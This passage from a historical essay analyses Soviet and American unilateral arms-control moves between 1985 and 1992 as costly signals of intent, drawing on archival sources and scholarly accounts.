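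It is much harder to credit the moratorium with the wider improvement in relations. In February 1987, the month the moratorium ended, the Soviet Union stopped insisting that any agreement on intermediate-range missiles also settle the dispute over missile defence. It later agreed to eliminate its newly deployed SS-23 missiles, according to documents described by the History News Network. Giving up missiles that the United States wanted gone was a larger concession than a pause in testing, and it led to a treaty that December.

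Accounts also differ on why Soviet policy changed. Azrael (1995), in *The Role of U.S. Policy in the Emergence of Perestroika*, argued that the tougher American policy after 1981 strongly influenced the timing and pace of Gorbachev's reforms. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, gives more weight to Gorbachev's revulsion at nuclear weapons. Gorbachev remembered new Politburo colleagues coming to him "in a state of shock" after they began receiving secret papers on nuclear matters. If Zubok is right, the testing halt was an honest signal that most American officials misread, though those officials had some reason to think that pressure was working if Azrael is right. Both accounts could be partly true.

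### A halt by a state that was not ahead

The Soviet Union was not the overall leading power in 1985. Its nuclear arsenal was at least as large as the American one, but its economy was much smaller, and it feared American progress in missile defence. Each government described itself as the threatened one. Reagan said that the United States lagged in modern weapons, while Gorbachev reminded him that American bases surrounded the Soviet Union and Soviet bases did not surround the United States.

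The Soviet moratorium is therefore an imperfect test of a theory about leading powers. A state that expects to lose the next round of an arms race has a selfish reason to propose ending the race. A leading power that expects to win would give up more by stopping, so the same halt would be better evidence of restraint and harder to attribute to weakness.

But a leading power can also have just finished building. If it then proposes that everyone stop, its rival will suspect an attempt to make the lead permanent, much as Reagan suspected Gorbachev, and will have more to lose by agreeing than Reagan did. The rival would learn more about the leader's intentions if the leader stopped alone and kept to the halt while the rival caught up. Gorbachev took a comparable risk for 19 months, but the US government already felt strong enough to refuse him. A weaker rival might watch a leader's halt more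 closely, because it has more to fear from a trick and more to gain from a real halt.

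## Gorbachev's force cuts, 1988–1989

In 1988 the Soviet economy was much weaker than the American one, but Soviet forces in Europe had far more tanks and guns than NATO. On 7 December Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut those forces without waiting for NATO to cut its own. His test moratorium had left every Soviet weapon in place, but the new cuts removed some of the units that an invasion of Western Europe would have needed first.

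### What Gorbachev announced

Gorbachev (1988), in *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, promised to reduce the armed forces by 500,000 people within two years. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and be disbanded by 1991. Soviet forces in those three countries would shrink by a total of 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks, and would also lose assault landing units and units equipped to cross rivers under fire. The remaining divisions would take on an "unambiguously defensive" structure. The cuts in these countries and the European part of the Soviet Union would total 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*.

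A newspaper report from the time, archived on Papers Past, put the Soviet armed forces at 5.3 million. The figures for Eastern Europe below come from the Los Angeles Times article *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, which drew on the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

| Soviet forces | Before | Announced cut | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All armed forces | 5.3 million | 500,000 | 9% |
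| Troops in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary | about 500,000 | 50,000 | 10% |
| Tank divisions in Eastern Europe | 14 | 6 | 43% |

The Soviet side would still be well ahead after the cuts. By the Heritage Foundation's count, the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in Eastern Europe, would keep twice as many tanks as NATO between the Atlantic and the Urals, two and a half times as much artillery and one and a half times as many combat aircraft. William Waldegrave, a British minister, expected a larger lead in tanks. He told Parliament a week after the speech that the Pact's lead in tanks and artillery would fall only from about 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1 (Hansard, 1988).

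Gorbachev also declared that every country should have "freedom of choice" about its political system, without exception. Since 1968 the Soviet Union had claimed a right, known as the Brezhnev Doctrine, to intervene in allied countries to protect socialism. Gorbachev knew his audience would take the speech as giving up that claim.

### Why the cuts were costly

The choice of units revealed more about Soviet intentions than the total of 500,000, because any government that wants to save money can send conscripts home. To advance quickly across Germany, an army needs tank divisions near the border, and bridging equipment and assault boats to cross several large rivers. An army that means only to defend itself has much less use for this crossing equipment. Giving up tank and river-crossing units would therefore weaken an aggressive Soviet Union more than a restrained one, as Kydd's model requires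 of a costly signal.

Kydd applied his model to Gorbachev's whole policy, treating the speech as one of a series of steps that included the 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the 1989 decision to let the East European allies go their own way. Forsberg's *Power, interests and trust* (1999) also treats the growth of trust as central to the period.

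Gorbachev had a military reason for choosing these units. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war, so Soviet strategy called for a fast offensive to disable those weapons before NATO could launch them. According to Evangelista's *Explaining the Cold War's end* (2014), Gorbachev wanted to reverse this strategy so that a war in Europe would be less likely to turn nuclear. Much of the thinking came from Western peace researchers, including German specialists who had worked out detailed plans for armies with a "structural inability to attack". Soviet academics brought such ideas to Moscow.

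Soviet troops in Eastern Europe also kept communist governments in power, so withdrawing some troops loosened Soviet control. In December 1988, Gorbachev could promise free choice without giving anything up. But the promise encouraged people in Eastern Europe to find out whether he meant it, and keeping it would then require large sacrifices.

A sceptic could still argue that the cuts were too small to distinguish an aggressive Soviet Union from one that was not. With a two-to-one lead in tanks, an aggressive one could have attacked after bringing up reinforcements, and a relaxed NATO might have been slower to respond. The cuts mainly removed the Soviet ability to attack by surprise. According to Bowen's *Getting Your Message Across* (2021), American intelligence analysts concluded in September 1989 that the cuts would "extend the preparation time" for an attack without ruling one out.

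A larger Soviet troop cut had not reassured Washington in 1960. That January, Nikita Khrushchev announced a unilateral cut of 1.2 million troops, about a third of the army. Bowen found that the Eisenhower administration understood this as an attempt at reassurance but did not change its view of Soviet intentions, partly because Khrushchev was building up nuclear missiles. He had also recently threatened the Western position in Berlin. Gorbachev cut fewer than half as many troops, but he was also trying to reduce nuclear weapons and was making no threats.

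### The sceptics and the pause

American intelligence agencies had not expected the speech. Two weeks earlier, according to papers published by the National Security Archive (2018), they had judged that Moscow would prefer to negotiate mutual reductions with NATO. They thought it might withdraw some troops from Hungary for political effect, or reorganize its army in a way that made it more effective and present this as a unilateral cut.

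Douglas MacEachin, who directed the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, was testifying to a Senate committee while Gorbachev spoke. He told the senators that if, a week earlier, his analysts had predicted a cut of 500,000 troops, "we would have been told we were crazy". They had struggled to get a hearing even for predictions of cuts of 50,000 or 60,000. Officials whose view of the Soviet Union made such an offer seem almost impossible should have doubted that view once the offer came.

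Some people changed their minds quickly. General Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander, called the cuts "the most significant step since NATO was founded". Italy's defence minister saw the public's reassurance as a problem. He told an American envoy in Rome that it was hard to maintain support for military spending because parliaments were "becoming infected with the sense of diminished threat".

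Gorbachev met President Reagan and President-elect George H.W. Bush on an island in New York harbour on the day of the speech. Reagan said that what he had heard of it "all sounded good to him". Bush said he would need some time to review the issues.

The first doubts were about details. The Heritage Foundation asked whether the divisions would come mainly from Czechoslovakia and Hungary, or from the 19 first-rate divisions in East Germany that threatened NATO most. It also asked whether the army would destroy the 5,000 tanks, store them or station them further back. Time and good intelligence could settle these questions, but not why Gorbachev was making the cuts or how long he would stay in power.

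In January 1989 Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that Gorbachev was "interested in making trouble within the Western alliance" through a peace offensive. He also said that the Cold War was not over, according to The National Interest's *George Bush and the Spring of 1989*. Scowcroft later wrote that Gorbachev's UN speech had created optimism "with a largely rhetorical flourish", though Gorbachev had used it to announce the largest Soviet troop cut in almost thirty years. On 9 February Bush told Congress that the Soviet Union still had a powerful military machine serving objectives that often conflicted with American ones. His administration spent months reviewing its policy, and he did not meet Gorbachev again until December.

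In April the intelligence agencies set out their disagreement in a joint estimate. Some analysts saw the new Soviet policies as largely tactical, a way to get "breathing space" from the competition, and saw a serious risk that Moscow would return to its old behaviour once its economy had improved. Others saw a fundamental rethinking of Soviet interests that they expected to last. Both groups knew about the cuts, but they disagreed about how Moscow would behave in the future, and cuts that a later government could reverse did little to settle that.

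In May Gorbachev told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that he would withdraw 500 tactical nuclear weapons from Eastern Europe. Evangelista cites evidence that Bush and Scowcroft saw this almost entirely as an attempt to upstage Baker. On 12 May Bush said in a speech in Texas that a new relationship had to be earned because "promises are never enough".

Later that month, however, Bush proposed that both alliances cut their conventional arms and that the two superpowers reduce their troops in Europe. This was a step towards reciprocation, but it is weak evidence that he had come to trust Gorbachev, because he was losing a contest for European opinion and wanted to take the lead in the negotiations.

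### Checking the withdrawals

Gorbachev's government disagreed about what he had promised. At a Politburo meeting on 27 December 1988, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accused the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, of weakening the promise. Gorbachev had spoken of an exclusively defensive structure, but the Defence Ministry wanted to speak only of a defensive "orientation". Yazov answered that the army would make the change by withdrawing tanks, while the motorized rifle regiments, which could also take part in an offensive, would stay. Shevardnadze wanted as much openness as possible because the West would be watching every step.

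Gorbachev himself was less open. When Shevardnadze and another Politburo member suggested publishing more figures, he objected that Soviet citizens would learn how large the military budget was. He had told colleagues in November that the country spent more than twice as much as the United States on its military, and that if this came out, "our new foreign policy will go to hell". Publishing the full budget would have let foreign governments measure his restraint, but he was afraid to reveal its size.

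The withdrawals were easier to check than work inside a closed laboratory, and by October 1989 American intelligence had good evidence of them. The National Intelligence Council (1989) reported that about half the promised units and equipment had left Eastern Europe, roughly halfway through the two years. Its analysts judged that the withdrawal was real and would significantly reduce the combat capability of Soviet forces there. They also believed Moscow would not cheat for a short-term advantage, because the West would almost certainly find out quickly.

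The same memorandum also contained findings that sceptics could cite. The army was adding an artillery battalion to each remaining tank division and enlarging battalions from 18 guns to 24. The reorganization might eventually require about 2,000 more armoured troop carriers. The Council expected a smaller, more modern force, best suited to defence but still capable of limited offensives, and thought the Soviet government had not been entirely frank about these changes. The Politburo's argument over Yazov's plan for the remaining divisions was secret, but outsiders could see the plan's results.

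Confirmation that the tanks were leaving did not satisfy the White House. In a directive of 22 September, the Bush administration had already called for changes in Soviet forces and institutions that a later government could reverse only "at great cost". Its main concern had shifted from whether Gorbachev would keep his word to what would remain if he or a successor changed course.

Bowen's explanation is that officials believe a rival's signal when they see its leader risking his own position to send it. He finds that Gorbachev's defiance of his generals convinced the Americans that the signal was sincere. But that defiance also made it seem likelier that hardliners would remove him and undo his policies, which made his promises less valuable. Bowen counts the case as a success because American officials read the message correctly. By Kydd's standard it was at best a partial success, because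 they did not change their estimate of Soviet intentions enough to act differently.

### The refusal to use force

In 1989 the communist governments of Eastern Europe began to lose power, and Gorbachev let it happen. He encouraged the Polish leader, Wojciech Jaruzelski, to negotiate with the opposition movement Solidarity and to accept its victory in free elections. In March he told Soviet ambassadors to the allied countries, many of them critics of his policy, "We are excluding the possibility of bloody methods." The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November, exactly a year after the Soviet defence council had ordered plans for withdrawing troops from Eastern Europe.

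These events were a much stronger test of Soviet intentions than the tank withdrawals. An aggressive Soviet Union might have given up six tank divisions to lull NATO, but it would hardly have given up Eastern Europe, which it had held since 1945 and which gave it a forward position against the West. By the end of the year, an outside observer had good reason to think Gorbachev was either restrained or unable to act.

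Bush met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989. Gorbachev told him that "we don't consider you an enemy anymore", and Evangelista writes that the personal relationship formed there convinced Bush that the Cold War had ended. Bowen also dates the change in Bush's view to Malta. Other members of the administration took longer, and some were convinced only by the reunification of Germany in 1990 or by Soviet cooperation in the war against Iraq.

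The order of events suggests that Soviet inaction moved Bush more than the cuts did. He had known about the cuts for a year, and his intelligence agencies had told him they were real, but his administration was still asking for proof in September. He changed his mind within weeks of the Wall's fall. But the Malta meeting and the revolutions came so close together that nobody can separate their effects with confidence.

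Bush may also have been responding to Soviet weakness. Bowen notes that by this time Gorbachev badly needed Western help and was in no position to resist the changes in Eastern Europe. Evangelista disagrees, quoting Robert Zoellick, an aide to Baker, who thought that the 380,000 Soviet troops in East Germany were "means enough for obstruction". Gorbachev could at least have made German unification slow and dangerous.

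The cuts still mattered to the outcome. They made the promise of free choice more credible to East Europeans, who had more to lose than the Americans if it proved false. The intelligence reports also made it harder for sceptics in Washington to claim that nothing had changed on the ground. Rosato's view that the superpowers still mistrusted each other as the Cold War ended fits the White House for most of 1989 but fits Western parliaments much less well.

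### Did a failing economy force the cuts?

The most serious objection to treating the cuts as a signal is that Gorbachev had no choice. In *Cold War Endgame*, the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth attribute the end of the Cold War largely to Soviet economic decline, stressing the cost of competing with richer countries and of selling energy cheaply to East European allies. If decline forced the Soviet Union to retreat, an aggressive government would have retreated too, and the cuts would be a case of pooling.

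There is good evidence that Gorbachev made the cuts partly to save money. He complained to the Politburo about military spending and wanted to move resources into the civilian economy. MacEachin had been predicting on economic grounds that Gorbachev would have to reduce the military's share of resources. But the Soviet Union was not about to collapse in 1988. The historian Stephen Kotkin called it "lethargically stable", and according to a review in American Affairs, Zubok argues that Gorbachev's reforms, rather than the problems they were meant to cure, destroyed the system.

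A state that has to save money can still choose what to cut. Gorbachev could have closed garrisons deep inside the Soviet Union, bought fewer ships or cut aid to distant allies, and left the tank divisions near the German border in place. Khrushchev had also wanted to save money and labour, but he spent part of the savings on missiles. Gorbachev could also have offered the same cuts in the negotiations due to open in Vienna and asked NATO for something in exchange, as American analysts had expected.

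An example with invented figures shows how much an observer could learn from which units the Soviet government chose to withdraw. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 20 percent chance that the government was restrained, and that economic trouble gave a restrained government an 80 percent chance of cutting 500,000 troops and an aggressive one a 60 percent chance. The size of the cut alone should raise the analyst's estimate to only 25 percent. If a restrained government making such a cut would include its forward tank and river-crossing units half the time, and an aggressive one a tenth of the time, learning that those units were leaving should raise the estimate to about 63 percent.

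That result depends heavily on the last figure. A sceptic might say that an aggressive government would give up the units NATO feared most, since that would be the best way to make NATO relax. But it would also have lost its best chance of a surprise attack, and the West would have had time to notice if it tried to rebuild those units.

Another version of the objection is that Soviet generals themselves wanted a pause so that a stronger economy could later give them better weapons. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, argued in 1987 that a major purpose of Soviet economic reform was to increase military power in the long run. If he was right, there should be signs that generals pressed for the cuts. The American analyst William Odom found nine former officers who recalled in 1995 that they had thought significant cuts were necessary.

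Evangelista found the opposite in the documents. In April 1988 the Foreign Ministry asked a civilian institute to draft a plan for reductions, and the Defence Ministry declined an invitation to take part. When Gorbachev ordered the General Staff to study reductions that summer, it considered cutting 300,000 to 700,000 troops, but only as part of an agreement with the West. The civilians wanted a unilateral cut of about a million troops. Gorbachev presented his decision to the Politburo in November, with Yazov present, but did not give the numbers. Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, a former air force commander, told Evangelista that generals and their wives had a common enemy, "disarmament and détente".

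This evidence is stronger than Odom's interviews because it shows what officials did at the time. It counts against the idea that the cuts were a military plan for a later comeback, but it does not show that Gorbachev would have made them if the Soviet Union had been rich. Evangelista thinks that Gorbachev, given his dislike of military force, would not have sent troops into Eastern Europe even if the country had had plenty of oil money. That is an untestable judgment about his character. Wohlforth has conceded that explaining Gorbachev's particular choices requires attention to personality, ideas and domestic politics.

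The economic objection is still partly valid. A government that holds back because it is poor may stop when it becomes rich, whichever forces it cut first. This worried the analysts who feared a Soviet return to "combative behavior", and the cuts could reassure them only if the disbanded units would be hard to rebuild.

### What the restraint cost

Gorbachev got less in return than he had hoped. He had wanted to move quickly with Bush, the new president, and his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev called 1989 "The Lost Year". The National Security Archive's editors argue that Bush's pause delayed nuclear reductions that were available when he took office. By the time the two leaders met at Malta, Gorbachev was losing the ability to deliver what he had offered. A speaker at a Gorbachev Foundation (2014) round table disagreed, crediting Bush for not acting rashly and arguing that a slower pace gave both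 sides time to learn new ways of dealing with each other.

The army's resentment did more harm. Before the speech, Chernyaev had advised Gorbachev to make the generals feel included and to prepare housing for the officers who would come home or retire early. The government never fully followed this advice. Many officers blamed Gorbachev for giving up positions that the Soviet Union had lost millions of lives to win in the Second World War.

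Some in the Soviet military undermined Gorbachev's agreements. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. In the preceding weeks the Soviet military had moved huge stocks of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. It also reassigned three army divisions to the navy and claimed that the limits did not cover them. These actions gave the West a reason for doubt just as it had come to believe Gorbachev. Soviet negotiators apparently first learned from their Western counterparts how much equipment had moved. Shevardnadze, whom the military had misled, resigned that December, and Evangelista thinks the episode may have contributed to his decision.

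The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991. In August Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the General Staff, joined Yazov and the head of the KGB in a coup against Gorbachev. The coup failed after three days, and Akhromeyev killed himself. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved. NATO later expanded into former Soviet territory, and a vocal minority in Russia argues that the Cold War never really ended.

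The force cuts explain only a small part of the Soviet collapse. The economy, nationalism in the republics and the political freedoms that Gorbachev introduced all weakened the state, and most of its army and all its strategic nuclear forces were still in place when it broke up. A later leader could easily read the collapse as a warning that a state that makes concessions first will lose everything, but a narrower warning is better supported. A government that weakens its own military to reassure a rival needs to provide for the officers who lose out, since they may be able to stop the policy or remove the leader who made it.

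## The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–1992

The failed coup of August 1991 left American officials unsure who would control the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. On 27 September President Bush announced large cuts in American tactical weapons without waiting for an agreement, and eight days later Gorbachev announced very similar cuts. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, each added further measures in January 1992. Historians call these four announcements the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. No unilateral step in the previous three decades had drawn so close a match.

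### A package made in three weeks

The plotters had held Gorbachev in Crimea, and one scholar whom Bidgood and Revill quote describes the result as a "loss of civilian control over the Soviet nuclear arsenal". Bush told Americans that he did not think the danger of a nuclear attack had grown during the coup. The likely break-up of the Soviet Union may have worried his officials more. By September, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were likely to become independent and inherit the warheads on their territory (Koch, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, 2018). Those three republics held more than 3,000 long-range weapons, and tactical weapons were scattered over 14 of the 15 republics, though the Americans did not yet know this (National Security Archive, 2021).

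Tactical warheads caused particular concern because they were smaller and easier to carry off. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a loose coalition of opposition groups with an armed wing, tried and failed to seize some in the early 1990s. The Soviet military had begun moving such weapons out of most of the outlying republics but had not finished when Bush spoke.

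On 5 September Bush's senior advisers met to discuss the future of the Soviet Union. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, wanted to encourage it to break up quickly, while Bush thought even a weak central government was better than a violent collapse. Bush had also asked whether the armed forces could do anything "to save money" and show that the United States recognized how the world had changed. A small group then put together the package in about three weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. The State Department was not involved until the last moment. Cheney's staff thought some of the weapons were essential to reassure allies, but they could see that Bush meant to go ahead.

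Allied leaders and Gorbachev received letters only hours before the speech. When Bush telephoned Gorbachev at 9:22 that morning, Gorbachev said he had already discussed the letter with colleagues from the defence and foreign ministries, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991). Bush also telephoned Yeltsin, with whom he had never discussed an arms control proposal.

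Bidgood and Revill suggest that Bush's personal approach to Gorbachev may have helped. But advance warning alone cannot explain why Bush's announcement was better received than the Soviet test moratorium of 1985. Reagan had about a day's notice of the moratorium, more than Gorbachev received in 1991, and the White House still dismissed it. By 1991 the two governments had signed several arms agreements and had worked together against Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait.

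### What each side offered

The table combines each side's two announcements. START is the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that Bush and Gorbachev had signed on 31 July.

| | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | All ground-launched tactical weapons; many naval ones | All nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for short-range missiles; half the air-defence warheads, half the air-launched tactical weapons and a third of the naval ones |
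| Withdraw to storage | Remaining tactical weapons from ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | The same, plus the remaining air-defence warheads |
| Take off alert | Strategic bombers; Minuteman II missiles due for elimination under START | Strategic bombers; 503 long-range missiles |
| Cancel or stop | In September, mobile versions of two long-range missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers; in January, production of the Peacekeeper missile and of a new submarine warhead, and B-2 bombers beyond the first 20 | In October, a small mobile missile and a new short-range missile for bombers; in January, production of two types of bomber and of existing long-range cruise missiles |

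Bush's September cuts to American forces did not depend on a Soviet response, though his proposals for talks and a further treaty on long-range weapons did. Gorbachev's main cuts were also unconditional, but he offered to eliminate all naval tactical weapons, and to put his tactical air force's bombs into central storage, only if the United States did the same. Matching the storage offer would have removed American nuclear weapons from Europe, which neither Washington nor most of its allies would accept. Koch thinks Soviet leaders probably expected the United States to refuse both offers.

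In January 1992 Bush stopped several programmes unconditionally, then made a larger, conditional offer. If Russia eliminated all its land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the United States would scrap its Peacekeepers, leave one warhead on each Minuteman and remove about a third of the warheads on its submarine missiles. Yeltsin replied the next day with his own proposals. The United States rejected his proposal to end combat patrols by missile submarines. Both governments gave up the weapons they needed least without conditions, but set conditions on the ones they valued more.

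### The Soviet debate

Bidgood and Revill, citing the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, write that many senior political and military officials in Moscow doubted that the American offer was genuine and needed persuading before they would support a positive answer. The doubts caused little delay. On 5 October an American delegation landed in Moscow to argue for a favourable reply, and soon afterwards the Foreign Ministry gave the delegation's leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would make that evening. Koch writes that the Soviet response went further than the most optimistic American official would have predicted.

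Chernyaev wrote in his diary, in a passage the National Security Archive has translated, that aides rushed Gorbachev onto television so that he would not seem to be acting "at the Americans' bidding". Osgood's GRIT plan had allowed for this worry by having the first side invite a response without demanding one.

Expected savings made the Soviet reply easier to defend. In mid-October Vitaly Katayev, a senior official for the defence industry, estimated that the whole Soviet package would save 12,150 million roubles and cost 1,117 million to carry out, a net saving of 11,033 million. Bidgood and Revill suggest that the expected savings may have won over some doubters. But Katayev made this estimate after Gorbachev's speech, so it shows what officials expected, not what had persuaded them. The tactical weapons cuts also seem to account for only about 7 percent of the net saving. In the memorandum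 containing the estimate, published by the National Security Archive, they appear to save 1,758 million roubles and cost 960 million. The package also included a cut of 700,000 troops.

The most drastic proposal Soviet leaders seriously considered was giving up all their nuclear-armed bombers, which would have left them with long-range nuclear weapons only on land and in submarines. The defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who had served in the air force, rejected the idea.

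Soviet officials also rejected Bush's proposal to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The American delegation reported that the reaction was uniformly and strongly negative, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Analysis of Soviet President Gorbachev's Responses to President Bush's Initiatives* (1991). Land-based missiles were the core of the Soviet force, while the United States had most of its multiple-warhead missiles at sea. Some Soviet officials suspected that Washington wanted a strategic advantage. Bush's January offer included cuts to submarine warheads, which partly addressed this objection.

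Moscow was also cautious about the command and control of strategic weapons, the subject that had most alarmed Washington. On 7 October the American envoy, Reginald Bartholomew, pointed out that Gorbachev's speech had not answered Bush's proposal for talks on the subject, according to the National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of the Consultations* (1991). In the same week, Soviet officials matched one American proposal, rejected another as a possible trick and answered a third only in part. They evidently judged each proposal by its effect on Soviet forces rather than by a single view of American intentions.

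### Moscow's own reasons

American analysts thought Gorbachev's motives were mainly political. According to the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), the Soviet government wanted to keep the republics from acquiring nuclear weapons and to present itself as a reliable negotiating partner. Eliminating artillery shells and short-range missile warheads would remove most of the tactical warheads outside Russia. The leaders of Ukraine and Kazakhstan had made clear that they resented the idea of Russia acquiring all the warheads.

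Gorbachev therefore had to reassure the republics too, and the promise to eliminate the weapons was as useful for persuading Kiev as Washington. The republics might have refused to send their warheads to Russia if they thought Moscow would add them to its arsenal. Koch argues that they would be much more willing if Russia was going to destroy the warheads and the United States was doing the same.

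The cuts were less of a sacrifice than they would have been a few years earlier. Soviet planners had intended tactical weapons for a deep offensive into Western Europe, but the Warsaw Pact had since dissolved and Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe, a withdrawal that began with the 1988 cuts. Other parts of the package required even less sacrifice. The Soviet side told the Americans that 126 of the 503 missiles Gorbachev took off alert had already come off. Koch notes that the Soviet Union had already planned to retire the submarines Gorbachev listed, and that when he promised to go down to 5,000 warheads, it could not have sustained the 6,000 that START allowed.

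Gorbachev gave up a bargaining advantage by eliminating Soviet ground-based tactical nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had many more of these weapons than NATO and had hoped to trade that lead for cuts in Western aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs.

An example with invented figures shows how the coup could have changed the decision. Suppose guarding a stock of warheads costs a government 3, and it has an even chance of trading them for a concession worth 10. It will keep the warheads, because the expected gain of 5 is greater than the cost. If political disorder raises the cost, including the risk of theft, to 6, the government does better to scrap them, whether its rival is friendly or hostile.

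Bush's speech still made a difference, because it turned a likely negotiation into immediate action. American analysts thought that without it, Gorbachev would almost certainly have used the prospect of talks on tactical weapons as a reason to keep them under central control. Talks would have left the weapons in place for longer, which was Bush's own argument against negotiating.

### A cheap concession, quickly matched

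The American cuts also gave up little that the military wanted to keep. Sokov and Potter report that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had first proposed eliminating all tactical weapons on ships and submarines, which was more than Bush announced. Civilians in Cheney's department insisted on keeping warheads for the navy's cruise missiles in storage, and the government did not decide to retire them until 2010. Many officers thought that accurate conventional weapons, which had just performed well in the war against Iraq, could do many of the jobs that had once required nuclear ones.

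Political pressure also favored the cuts. Earlier in September the Senate had voted against funding the two mobile missiles and the bomber missile that Bush cancelled a few weeks later. European allies were increasingly unwilling to accept new ground-launched nuclear weapons, and in 1990 NATO had called for an agreement with Moscow to eliminate nuclear artillery in Europe. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, called the planned European version of the bomber missile "a terrible program".

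The September package was a weak signal by Kydd's standard, because an aggressive American government could also have given up those weapons, saved the money and relied on its new conventional arms. The budget vote and the allies' objections were public, so Soviet officials could have worked out much of this.

The naval measures were probably the most informative part of the initiatives. Gorbachev had proposed removing tactical nuclear weapons from ships when he met Bush at Malta in 1989, and Washington had resisted the idea for years (National Security Archive 2016). In 1991 Bush conceded a point that mattered to Moscow. The concession may have seemed a bigger sacrifice than it was, because few outsiders knew how willing the admirals were to give up the weapons.

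Gorbachev's quick reply is therefore poor evidence that he had come to trust the United States. Each government already had good reasons to give up the same kind of weapon, and each could do so whatever it thought of the other's aims. Gorbachev might well have accepted Bush's invitation without trusting him, just as Reagan would probably have refused to join the test moratorium even if he had trusted Gorbachev.

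A concession that requires little sacrifice can still be worth making. It can remove dangerous weapons and give a rival's leaders a public occasion to do something they want to do but find hard to justify. Washington had more to gain from the Soviet response than from its own cuts, since Soviet warheads were the ones that might go missing. It therefore made sense to make an easy offer that invited an equally easy response. A greater sacrifice would have given Moscow stronger evidence of American intentions, but winning agreement from Cheney's Defense Department and the allies might have taken much longer than three weeks.

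### The results

The United States removed about 1,000 nuclear artillery shells and 700 warheads for its Lance missiles from Europe, and destroyed them along with about 400 more held at home. It also destroyed about half its naval tactical weapons. Between December 1990 and December 1994 the whole American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979. Koch attributes this largely to the initiatives and writes that the United States has never cut so many weapons in so short a time.

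NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear dangers, estimates that the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service on both sides, while Sokov and Potter put the reduction at 25,000 or more. Much of the difference probably arises because outsiders never learned how many tactical warheads the Soviet Union had in 1991. American intelligence agencies estimated between 7,500 and 15,000. An unofficial estimate that Sokov and Potter consider authoritative is almost 22,000, though it may include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

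The initiatives also led to a halt in nuclear testing, which nobody had asked for in September. On 5 October, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing for a year. This was a small concession, because it had not tested for a year already. Bush told him that the United States was "reluctant on testing", but members of Congress from both parties took up the idea, and in October 1992 Bush signed a law that stopped American tests. Bidgood and Revill report that the halt has held ever since. Gorbachev's 19-month moratorium in the 1980s had not led to a comparable result.

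Bush's January proposal on multiple warheads led to the START II treaty within a year. The treaty never entered into force, so this part of the programme achieved less than the parts the two governments announced without a treaty.

### What nobody verified

Neither government had a right to inspect the other's tactical weapons. This was partly an American choice, because Gorbachev had proposed a binding treaty on them with verification, but the Bush administration was not ready to negotiate. The Soviet Union broke up soon afterwards.

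The two sides agreed to send each other progress reports. *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary* (Chernyaev 1991) contains a paper that Gorbachev handed to Bush on 29 October, which set deadlines for eliminating each type of weapon, from 1995 for the naval ones to 2000 for artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. The Russian reports became less and less informative, according to Koch, and then the exchange ended. From 1997 Russia and NATO exchanged figures for the percentage of weapons they had cut, but this stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999.

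In 2004 Russia announced that it had cut its tactical nuclear weapons by 75 percent, but that percentage means little without a starting number. The cut would have left fewer than 1,900 warheads from a stockpile of 7,500, or 5,500 from a stockpile of 22,000.

The two sides also disagreed about what they had promised to do with the weapons they kept. The Americans took "central storage" to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that would use the warheads. The Russians meant any store under the control of the 12th Main Directorate, the defence ministry department that guards nuclear warheads. Some of those stores were at naval bases, so a navy could keep its warheads within easy reach of its ships and still comply. American analysts had noticed the problem by November 1991. They counted 118 sites that supplied particular combat units and 28 larger national depots, and noted that the effect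 of the promise depended on which kind Gorbachev meant.

Russia's official position on the initiatives has changed several times. In 2004, about six months after declaring that it had almost finished the cuts, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives, which a Foreign Ministry official described as a gesture of "goodwill". In 2007 Vladimir Verkhovtsev, the general in charge of the warheads, said that Russia had eliminated all its warheads for ground-launched weapons. He said that Russia had promised a cut of only 64 percent and had exceeded it, and that it could put tactical weapons back on ships if necessary. In 2018 the Foreign Ministry declared that the initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today".

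Sokov and Potter infer that Russia most likely finished the promised cuts two or three years after disowning the promise, and about four years after the United States finished its own in 2003. If they are right, disowning the promise did not undo the cuts. A government can abandon a promise about where to store weapons much more easily than it can replace weapons it has dismantled.

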